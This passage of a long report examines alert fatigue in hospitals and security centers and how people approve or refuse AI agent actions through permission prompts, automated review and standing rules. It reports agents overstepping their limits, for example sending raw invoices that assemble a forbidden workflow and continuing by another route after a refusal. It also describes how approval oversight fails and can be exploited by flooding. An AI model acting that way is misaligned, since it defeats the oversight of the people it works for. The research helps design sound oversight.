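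People respond very differently when they can check a warning. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could open a display that showed whether an alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. They checked most alarms even when only a tenth were true, and they rarely ignored any. Raising the time to about 14 seconds in a third experiment changed little. A fourth experiment returned to the eight-second check but added another task, and students again ignored most of the alarms when only a tenth were true.

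Students got less done in the arithmetic task when they could check the alarms. In the groups where half of the alarms or fewer were true, they completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 when they couldn't check. The sessions were also short, with two blocks of about 13 minutes at most after practice, so we can't tell from them whether people would keep checking for months. Still, the results suggest that it is too pessimistic to assume probability matching when checks are quick and reviewers have time. Checking all 892 warnings in the example would take about two hours at eight seconds each, and 74 hours at five minutes each. Checking the 81 warnings of the strict setting would take about 11 minutes at the faster rate and seven hours at the slower one.

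### What people do when no warning appears

A warning system also affects what people do when it gives no warning. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes *compliance*, the tendency to do what a warning calls for, from *reliance*, the tendency to do nothing as long as no warning appears. Skitka's students relied too much in this narrower sense when they overlooked events that their aid had not announced.

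In theory, false alarms should lower compliance, because they make warnings less believable, and misses should lower reliance, because they make silence less reassuring. Experiments by Dixon and Wickens with a simulated drone largely fit this account. Operators had to navigate, search for targets and watch for system failures with help from an automated aid. False alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Operators who no longer trusted the aid's silence may have spent more time watching the gauges themselves, which would explain the second result.

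Researchers agree less about whether the two effects are separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In some experiments, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance while misses lowered only reliance, which suggests that false alarms are worse. In other work, each kind of error affected both responses. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that either kind of error did so, though they had not designed their experiments to detect it. If false alarms do lower both, a system that gives many of them could lead reviewers to ignore its warnings and also to spend time checking outputs that it had correctly left unflagged.

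Students in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues quickly noticed misses when they had time to check. When the share of containers without an alarm that were safe fell from 98% to 93%, students went from checking almost none of these containers to checking about 40%. When they also had an extra task to do, the same drop led them to check only about 9%.

At the base rate in the main example, an output without a warning is harmless 99.96% of the time at the sensitive setting and 99.91% at the strict one. Reviewers would have very few misses to notice at either setting, so reliance would probably stay very high at both, while compliance could differ enormously. This is a reason to care more about precision when harm is rare, but it also means that reviewers are unlikely to discover the harmful outputs that the software misses, so someone has to look for those separately.

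### When an override is the right decision

Hospitals have the longest record of people ignoring warnings. Prescribers consistently override more than 90% of drug-interaction warnings, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026). The review also cites research in British general practice in which override rates rose with the number of alerts, a pattern like the one Ancker and colleagues found for reminders. Neither result proves that volume alone causes overrides, because a system that gives more warnings may also give a larger share of useless ones.

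*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023 at a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Patients with at least one alert had about 11 on average.

Such figures do not prove alert fatigue, because an override may be the correct decision. Only 9.7% of these alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Those patients had probably tolerated it, so the prescribers had good reason to continue.

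Other figures from the same hospital suggest that prescribers weren't judging each alert on its merits. If they had been, they should have overridden a smaller share of alerts when the patient had no record of receiving the drug. But they overrode 98.8% of those alerts, compared with 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Many of the overrides may still have been right, because related drugs often carry little risk of a shared reaction, but prescribers could have been right that often by overriding nearly every alert without reading it.

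The reasons that prescribers enter for overriding alerts are a poor guide to why they override them. At the Alabama hospital, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8% of overrides. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a survey at a Japanese university hospital, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) found that 55% of responding physicians sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. Only a quarter of the staff responded, so those with strong views about alerts may be overrepresented.

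A better method is to have clinicians use patients' charts to decide which warnings in a random sample called for a change, without knowing what the prescriber did. The hospital then compares the override rate for those warnings with the rate for the others. If prescribers override 20% of the warnings that called for a change and 99% of the rest, they are reading the warnings and judging them well. If they override 99% of both, they have stopped reading them, even if most of the individual decisions look reasonable.

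Since such reviews take time, hospitals can use existing records to choose where to start. At the Alabama hospital, reviewers could set aside about 70% of the overrides because records suggest the patient had tolerated the drug before. That would leave roughly 30,000 with no record that the patient had received the drug. Having received a drug before doesn't prove that it is safe for a patient, who may have had a reaction that nobody recorded. The remaining cases deserve attention because inappropriate overrides carry about six times the risk of harm from a drug, according to earlier research that Masud and colleagues cite.

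AI might improve warnings by using more information about each patient, but the evidence so far is disappointing for drug interactions. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* (Ahmad Zuber, Che Roos and colleagues, 2026) found only ten studies that met its criteria. The AI models often performed well on their developers' data, but few had been tested on data from elsewhere, and the review found that clinically reliable support had not improved in proportion. Some of the studies reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. This measure doesn't account for the base rate, so when harmful cases are rare, a model can have an excellent score and still give mostly false warnings.

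### Security analysts and false alarms

The problem is even larger in security operations centers, where analysts look for attacks on an organization's computers. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites one center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about two to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly detected the activity they were meant to detect, but it had a legitimate business explanation. A better detector would not remove these alerts, because they were technically correct. The center would have to specify which activities are normal there.

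One of the few controlled experiments on this problem found that people don't always ignore alarms that are mostly false. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), 52 volunteers, recruited largely through computing mailing lists and courses, acted as junior security analysts. Each alarm reported that one user had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Participants had a guide for telling attacks from innocent causes, and they either escalated each alarm to a senior analyst or dismissed it. Half of the 50 alarms were true for one group, and only seven were true for the other.

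| | Half of alarms true | 14% of alarms true |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alarms (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| All decisions correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The two groups' detection of true alarms did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference. The second group was clearly slower, and a clearly larger share of the alarms it escalated were false. Much of the increase in false escalations follows from the base rate. Both groups classified about three quarters of the alarms correctly, and when fewer alarms are true, equally good judgment produces a larger share of false escalations. So the experiment doesn't show that false alarms made people worse at judging.

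The experiment does show that probability matching is not inevitable. These participants could check each alarm, had no other work to do and finished within an hour. One reported escalating more alarms than seemed necessary so as not to miss a threat. Real analysts face thousands of alerts, and a far smaller share of them are true. Layman and Roden mention another experiment, on malicious emails, in which detection suffered only when 99% of the alarms were false. The two results suggest that people can cope with mostly false warnings for a while, but perhaps not when true ones almost never appear.

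### Removing and repairing warnings

An organization can improve its warnings by removing the useless ones, repairing the faulty ones, ranking the rest, setting the threshold, and then monitoring precision over time. The order matters because the threshold applies to whatever warnings remain. If a third of them give reviewers nothing to act on, raising the threshold will discard useful warnings along with useless ones.

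The first warnings to consider removing are those that would not change what a careful person does. At the Japanese hospital, physicians particularly disliked an alert that appeared when they prescribed a "powerful drug" but required no action. They also disliked an alert about the hospital's lower reimbursement for prescriptions containing seven or more drugs. The hospital removed both, which eliminated about 13,000 interruptions a month.

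Takizawa and colleagues compared prescriptions in the 12 months before and after the alert was removed. Prescriptions of powerful drugs did not jump after the removal, and their share then began to decline slightly. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, which was statistically significant. The paper's summary understates that rise by reporting no significant change in prescribing. The team observed no patient harm connected with the removal, but the disliked alert seems to have had a small effect while it was in place.

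Removing useless warnings should also lead doctors to pay more attention to the useful ones, but the team didn't test this, the most important question. They measured only prescriptions that would have triggered the removed alerts. A hospital that repeats the comparison should also measure how doctors respond to a few of the serious warnings it keeps, before and after removing the others.

The next step is to repair faulty warnings, and a few usually cause much of the trouble. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues examined about 1,500 different interrupting alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them caused nearly half of all overrides. The team showed the most frequently overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinical and technical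 experts and asked why each alert existed and why staff overrode it. When the panel didn't know, the team interviewed the people who built the alert and those who received it.

Some faults had simple explanations. One alert, which staff overrode 99% of the time, warned physicians that nobody had verified a patient's medications. It often appeared because they had opened the record before the pharmacist finished. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment and could appear because of an old diagnosis of depression, even if the patient had come to the hospital for something else. Around half of the interruptions existed for regulatory or compliance reasons, so clinicians alone may not have the authority to remove them.

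A third alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match an infection. Its designers meant it for infection-control administrators, but a later change also sent it to bedside nurses, who saw the task as outside their job. When the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks in April 2023, the alert suddenly became much more common and accounted for almost 10% of overrides. The team recommended sending it silently to the administrators. Al Wahsh and colleagues don't report override figures after any repair, so their work is better evidence for how to find faults than for how much repairs help. Alruwaili and colleagues cite a study that offers some support for repair, in which kidney-related alerts tailored to the patient led to fewer inappropriate overrides than standard alerts did.

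Another common fix is an exclusion, which tells the software not to warn in a particular situation. For example, a security team may silence an alert about deleted tasks when an antivirus upgrade deletes them. Each exclusion can be sensible, but people seldom revisit them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. After three years, 86.7% of exclusions were still in force. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule they applied to was the collection's only protection against a type of attack.

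A long-standing exclusion may still be right, since the situation that prompted it may also have lasted. But removing one requires someone to know why it exists, and usually nobody has that job. An organization can record the reason for each exclusion, name a person responsible for it and set a date on which it expires unless that person renews it. Exclusions on warnings that have no backup are the most important to review.

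### Ranking warnings and choosing the threshold

Once the useless and faulty warnings are gone, the remaining ones should differ according to how serious they are. The Alabama prescribers overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often as the others. A severity label is unlikely to help if every warning interrupts the same way and can be dismissed with the same click. The most serious warnings could stop the work and require a specific decision, while minor ones could go in a list for later.

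It is better to rank warnings by the probability of harm multiplied by its size than by severity alone, because the most alarming warnings might also be the least likely to be true. A warning with a 2% chance of 500 units of harm has an expected harm of 10 units, so it should rank above one with a 50% chance of 10 units, which has an expected harm of 5. Reviewers can also use the probability directly. Manzey and colleagues cite work in which alarms that indicated the likelihood of a problem improved people's decisions when they had no other way to check.

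The threshold should then depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose, as in the earlier example of Reviewer B, that a missed harmful output does 20 units of harm and a wrongly stopped harmless one does 1 unit. Acting on a warning without checking it does more good than harm if its chance of being true exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Warnings at the sensitive setting are true 5.2% of the time, so acting on them unchecked does slightly more good than harm on average. Without warnings, the 50 harmful outputs would do 1,000 units of harm.

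| Total harm, if no warnings would mean 1,000 units | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers act on every warning | 912 | 210 |
| Reviewers act as often as warnings are true | 995 | 597 |

If reviewers match, the sensitive setting is almost worthless, even before counting their time, and the strict setting is far better in both rows. Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one adds about 811 warnings, of which only about five are true. That is a precision of 0.6%, far below the 4.8% that would justify acting on them. The sensitive setting's average precision hides this because it includes the good warnings that the organization would have had anyway. An organization should therefore judge a lower threshold by the warnings it adds. The sensitive setting would be better only if a missed harm were at least 155 times as bad as a wrongly stopped output, and even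 then only if reviewers acted on every warning.

Reviewers who check a warning before acting will stop fewer harmless outputs, but each check takes time. With the more sensitive setting, finding one more harmful output takes about 156 extra checks, or nearly eight hours of work at three minutes per check. That may be worthwhile if the harm is a death, but not if it is a typing error.

The threshold also has to fit the number of warnings that reviewers can check properly. Suppose they have time for 200. At the strict setting, they check all 81 warnings and find about 41 harmful outputs. At the sensitive setting, they check only 22% of the warnings and find about 10 harmful outputs if they work in no particular order. They would need to check nearly 800 to find 41. If software puts the 81 strongest warnings first, reviewers can check those and then use the remaining time on weaker ones, but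 those 119 extra checks would find less than one more harmful output on average. Managers can estimate capacity by timing careful checks under a normal workload. Counting the warnings that staff currently click through doesn't show how many they can check properly.

When nobody can check a warning, Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response if more than half of the warnings are true, since operators will tend to obey them all anyway. If fewer are true but ignoring a true warning would be disastrous, they suggest ordering operators to obey every warning, as airlines do with warnings of a possible midair collision. Such an order is practical only when warnings are rare enough to obey, so a hospital could not sensibly apply it to 100,000 allergy alerts a year.

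### Watching precision over time

A threshold that works today may stop working if the AI improves. Suppose a new version produces only 10 harmful outputs in 10,000 instead of 50, while the warning software keeps the same error rates. Precision at the strict setting falls from 51% to 17%, and precision at the sensitive setting falls to about 1%. Reviewers then see many more false warnings for each true one and may begin to ignore the warnings. The organization would then need a stricter threshold or a better second check.

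To measure precision, someone can recheck a random sample of warnings each month, including those that reviewers dismissed. If 51 of 100 sampled warnings are true, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 61%. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a fall to 17%, but not a fall of a few points. The organization should also measure precision separately for each type of warning, since an overall average can hide a few types with low precision.

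Counting warnings by type takes less work and can reveal problems sooner. The Mayo Clinic team plotted these counts and looked for points where the daily number at least doubled or halved. A sudden rise may come from a new hospital policy, a software update or someone deliberately flooding reviewers with warnings. A sudden fall deserves the same attention, because an exclusion may have silenced a warning that people still need.

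Random rechecks would find too few missed outputs to estimate a miss rate, so testers can also use seeded errors here, running known harmful cases through the software and counting how many produce no warning. They should repeat this whenever they change the threshold or add an exclusion, because both changes can raise precision while leaving more harmful outputs without a warning.

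## Asking people to approve an AI agent's actions

Software shows a warning when it has found some reason for concern, but an AI agent usually asks for permission because of the kind of action it is about to take, whether or not anything looks wrong. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which its coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user reads a short description, then approves or refuses. A refusal can stop a harmful action before it happens, which a review of the finished work can't do.

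### Why requests multiply

An agent completes a task through many small actions, and each one may trigger a request for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent to reorganize a program's login code. She may receive dozens of requests, one for each file change, command and call to another service. She can't easily approve them all beforehand, because the agent works out what it needs as it goes.

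Many requests also show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

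A reviewer can miss the harm in even an accurate request if it shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

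Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
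| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be due to chance (95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. The groups were small and the analysis was exploratory.

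Reviewing 100 requests would take a person about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with fuller ones that explain the consequences. The fuller descriptions also led people to refuse about 6 more of every 100 harmless requests, but to stop 31 more of every 100 unsafe ones. If missing an unsafe request does 20 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the fuller description is better only when more than about 1% of requests are unsafe, not counting the extra reading time. It therefore suits a few carefully selected requests better than a constant stream.

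### Four ways to ask

A designer can ask a person to approve each action, approve a plan, or set rules in advance. Software can also review the actions and send only some of them to a person. Products often combine these designs. Of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during the task, 14 let users write rules, and 16 let them limit which files or services the agent could reach.

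Asking a person to approve each action gives them a chance to stop every harmful step, provided they keep reading the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. It previously reported 93%.

Approving a plan interrupts her far less, and she can judge the plan against what she wanted, which she knows well. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans, mentioned earlier, suggests that people do engage with them, although a rejected plan may be inconvenient rather than dangerous. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. For example, she may approve a sensible plan to delete old test data, and the agent may then name the wrong folder.

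An agent can also ask for approval after planning but before finishing the work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents run from start to finish and leave users to inspect the result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the 48 participants in the 2025 study preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early error can otherwise spread and force a restart.

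Standing rules let users decide in advance which actions the agent may always take, which it may never take, and which it must ask about. These rules can be very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow programs such as Python to run any code, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

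Users may also find it hard to withdraw a permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Once they had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way to revoke it within the app, and older sessions kept the permission when reopened. Only six of the 21 research prototypes they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

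Automated review removes most of the interruptions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files without a check because reading changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because users can inspect and undo those edits. The AI classifier from the earlier warning-threshold example checks most other actions, and a person takes over approvals after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Wang and colleagues found no product that screened requests by risk, but this has changed quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans.

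Users may not know what the software decides for them. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and saw it create an email draft without asking. They argue that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant approval requests and an automated reviewer they can't inspect or control.

### Anthropic's test of people against software

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous.

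The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both auto mode and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 that auto mode missed. Having a person look at every request therefore added almost nothing here. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might have done better, but the experiment didn't include such a group.

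Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but it may also be that testers who read slowly got through fewer requests, so those who reached 50 were already the least careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it positioned the dangerous command at random, and random positioning would help to separate the two explanations.

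The size of the gap may not be reliable. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not risking their own files, and approving a dangerous command did them no harm. A developer whose customers depend on a database might take more care reading a command to delete it. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

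Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, so we can't tell how well testers distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless requests, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse requests in general, their d′ would be about 0.8, roughly half that of Reviewer B in the earlier example. That would mean they had some ability to spot danger but a strong tendency to approve.

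Data from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged a different share of sessions in each mode, the comparison across all sessions could be quite different.

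Even so, only very large errors could close a gap of 75 percentage points. For routine commands in long sessions, automated review probably catches more than a typical user who clicks through requests. The experiment is much weaker evidence about an expert who reviews one important change. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and in its earlier account it described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. The software developer Simon Willison, writing on his weblog the day after the announcement, agreed that constant approval doesn't work. He noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

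An independent test would need someone other than the software's vendor to choose the dangerous commands and publish the analysis plan in advance. Participants should work on projects they know, with a bonus for each dangerous command they stop and a penalty for each harmless one they refuse. The researchers should place the dangerous commands at random points and report how often people and the software each miss dangerous commands and refuse harmless ones. Most importantly, the test should include a group that sees only the requests an automated check is unsure about. If each person saw one dangerous command, about 190 people per group would give 80% power to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 25%.

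### When people write their own rules

Anthropic's testers answered one request at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better if they set rules beforehand. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

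One group approved or refused every action. A second group received only the ten actions that an AI model had picked out in an advance review. A third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
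| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of requests, but they did not clearly save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

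Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions came back to them for a decision. They approved 133 of those. Of the other 46 actions, 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

The rule-writers had weaker protection because they approved overreach more often than the first group when asked. Their "ask" rules alone don't explain the difference, since the first group also had to decide about every action. If the rule-writers had refused overreach as often as that group when asked, they would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than the first group did. Part of the difference may arise because cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer requests. But 31 of the 35 rule-writers saw a request to buy travel insurance, and 61% of them approved it, compared with 35% in the first group. Even if the other four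 had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%.

Yan can't say why this happened. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a hospital or company can't treat that feeling as evidence of protection.

Under automated review, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model had refused everything it sent to a person, it would have blocked all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. A person can approve those three, but may also approve overreaching actions that the model was right to flag.

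Yan's study was short, at about 11 minutes in total, and artificial, since nobody risked real money or data. Its four categories were broad, and people might choose "ask" less often if they could set more specific rules, such as one for payments above a certain amount. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

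### Why the catch rates differ

People who approved each action caught 59.6% of overreach in Yan's study, but only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's. The most likely reason for the gap is that the problem was much rarer in Anthropic's study. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon learned to expect it. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 harmless ones. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, rarity shifted people's criterion for reporting a target by about 1.8 standard deviations. A shift of that size would reduce a catch rate of 59.6% to about 6%, so rarity could account for the whole gap. Hossain and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. When half of all requests were unsafe, people who saw the short description caught 45% of the unsafe ones.

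Other differences probably contributed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of familiar actions, while Anthropic's testers saw computer commands. Yan had also asked her participants beforehand how they felt about similar actions, which may have prompted them to think about limits. The two studies also measured different things, because Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while some of the overreaching actions in Yan's study were unrequested but potentially useful. When asked about each action, Yan's participants refused a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a call to the airport to confirm a flight only 12%.

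The lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, because harmful requests are rare there too. The higher figure shows that the same kind of approval can work much better when people have few requests to answer, understand them and expect some to be wrong.

### How developers decide

Developers' accounts suggest that they check some permission requests more closely than others. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Many said they looked more closely when an action could write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) or when it was unexpected (64%). A third said they had become less careful over time.

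About 62% of them also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access. These preferences would make useful standing rules, because the people concerned have already decided.

Under pressure, developers may approve first and check later, if at all. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the generated work and only tested whether it ran. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approval as a preference. If someone approves 50 requests because she is tired, a system that learns from her choices could turn those approvals into a permanent rule.

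Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its requests to act without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers can study a code change for as long as they want, but to judge a request they have to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet, often while doing something else.

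Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained. The survey can't show cause and effect, and approving a familiar action quickly can be reasonable.

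Some developers may be supervising agents instead of approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They usually stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or changed more than they had asked (51%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Watching may therefore be a good way to correct an agent's work, but it is a weak safeguard against actions that cause damage within a second.

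### Choosing what reaches a person

An organization can decide which actions need approval by asking whether someone can undo them, how much harm they could do, and whether the reviewer can judge them. It should begin by removing access the agent doesn't need, since nobody has to review an action the agent can't take.

Making more actions reversible can reduce the number of approval requests. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletion to a recycle bin whenever the task allows. A reversible action can usually go ahead without a request, as long as the software keeps a record and someone would notice a mistake in time to undo it. Sending or reading confidential information can't be undone, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

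For actions that remain irreversible, the organization can estimate whether a request is worth the interruption. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, h the share of harmful requests the reviewer stops, L the harm in minutes of lost work and t the minutes she spends on each request. If wrong refusals cost little, asking is worthwhile when:

p × h × L > t

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action wastes 5,000 minutes. A reviewer who stops 17% of harmful actions saves an average of 51 seconds per request, more than the 16 seconds it takes to read a short one. If fatigue lowers her rate to 5%, she saves only 15 seconds, so the request is no longer worth making. But if software first approves most of the harmless actions, so that one request in 50 is harmful, she saves five minutes per request even at the 5% rate.

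The remaining question is whether she can tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A person is most useful when she knows something that the software doesn't. For example, software may recognize that an action is dangerous but wrongly conclude that the user agreed to it, as Anthropic found in most of the misses it examined. The user can say directly whether she agreed. She is much less useful when the answer depends on code she can't read. These examples show how the three criteria work together:

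| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm | Can the reviewer judge it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has saved earlier versions | Yes | Small | Yes, afterwards | Let it run and review the result |
| Send a letter to a patient | No | Serious | Yes, if she knows the patient | Ask, showing the letter and recipient |
| Run an unfamiliar script on live records | Perhaps not | Serious | Not from the command | Test it on a copy, or ask a specialist |
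| Delete all backups | No | Catastrophic | She should rarely need to | Forbid it |

An automated check can sort the cases that don't fit a simple rule. Hossain and colleagues propose three outcomes: allow the action, block it, or report that the evidence is incomplete. In their tests, blocking both violations and unclear cases reduced the unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and the harmless tasks it completed from 104 to 100. They suggest sending the unclear cases to a reviewer with a note of what is missing, so that the reviewer can allow useful work that would otherwise be blocked without approving everything else.

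The request should state what the user originally asked for, exactly what the agent will do, what the combined effect will be and whether anyone can undo it. The reviewer also needs better options than yes or no. Amazon's agent platform can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs. Reviewers who refuse a request should be able to choose between blocking one action and ruling out a whole approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, then saw the agent continue by another route and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

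The organization can use seeded errors here too. As in Anthropic's experiment, testers can change only the text of an occasional request, so that approving it runs nothing dangerous, and compare catch rates early and late in a session. If the catch rate falls, the organization should reduce the number of requests before asking reviewers to concentrate harder.

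## How either failure can be exploited, and how to prevent it

An attacker can also cause these failures deliberately, by sending requests until someone approves one or by making a harmful request look trustworthy. Training can have a similar effect without an attacker if it rewards an AI model for winning people's approval.

### One approval out of many requests

Many companies protect accounts with a second check. After someone enters the password, the employee's phone shows a request, which she should approve only if she is the one logging in. In September 2022, an intruder got past this check at Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the intruder had probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's own device. The intruder tried to log in repeatedly, sending the contractor a new request each time. The contractor didn't approve the first requests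 but eventually accepted one.

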